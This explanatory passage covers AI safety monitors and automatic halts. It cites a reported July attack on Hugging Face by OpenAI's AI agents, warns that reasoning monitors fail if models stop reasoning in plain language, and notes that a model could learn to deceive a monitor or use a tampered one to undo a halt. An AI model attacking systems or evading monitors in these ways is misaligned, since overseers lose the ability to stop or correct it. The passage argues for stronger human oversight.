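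Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are less certain to work. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) questions how effective they are. In it, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, notes that the agents in the July attack communicated and reasoned in ordinary language, which future models might not do. A company that relied on such a monitor to stop everything dangerous could become less careful even as the monitor missed more. People should therefore keep the right to stop a system themselves, even when every automatic signal looks normal.

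Automatic halts can be narrow. OpenAI's August plan included tools to stop tests by type of work, type of agent or task. The plan also had separate levels for containing a problem immediately, fixing it during training, and fixing it before the next run. A monitor could freeze one suspicious session without human approval, but alert a person before stopping a thousand sessions. Narrow halts also limit what an attacker could achieve by setting off the monitor.

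The monitor shouldn't be able to restart what it has stopped. If it could, someone who had tampered with it, or a model that had learned to deceive it, could use it to undo the halt. As with the factory button, a person who can see why the monitor acted should decide whether to restart.

An automatic stop also needs regular tests because it may fail when needed, as OpenAI's did on 20 September. A company could find such faults earlier by triggering the shutdown on healthy runs, which would cost about $43,000 each time for a run the size of Meta's.
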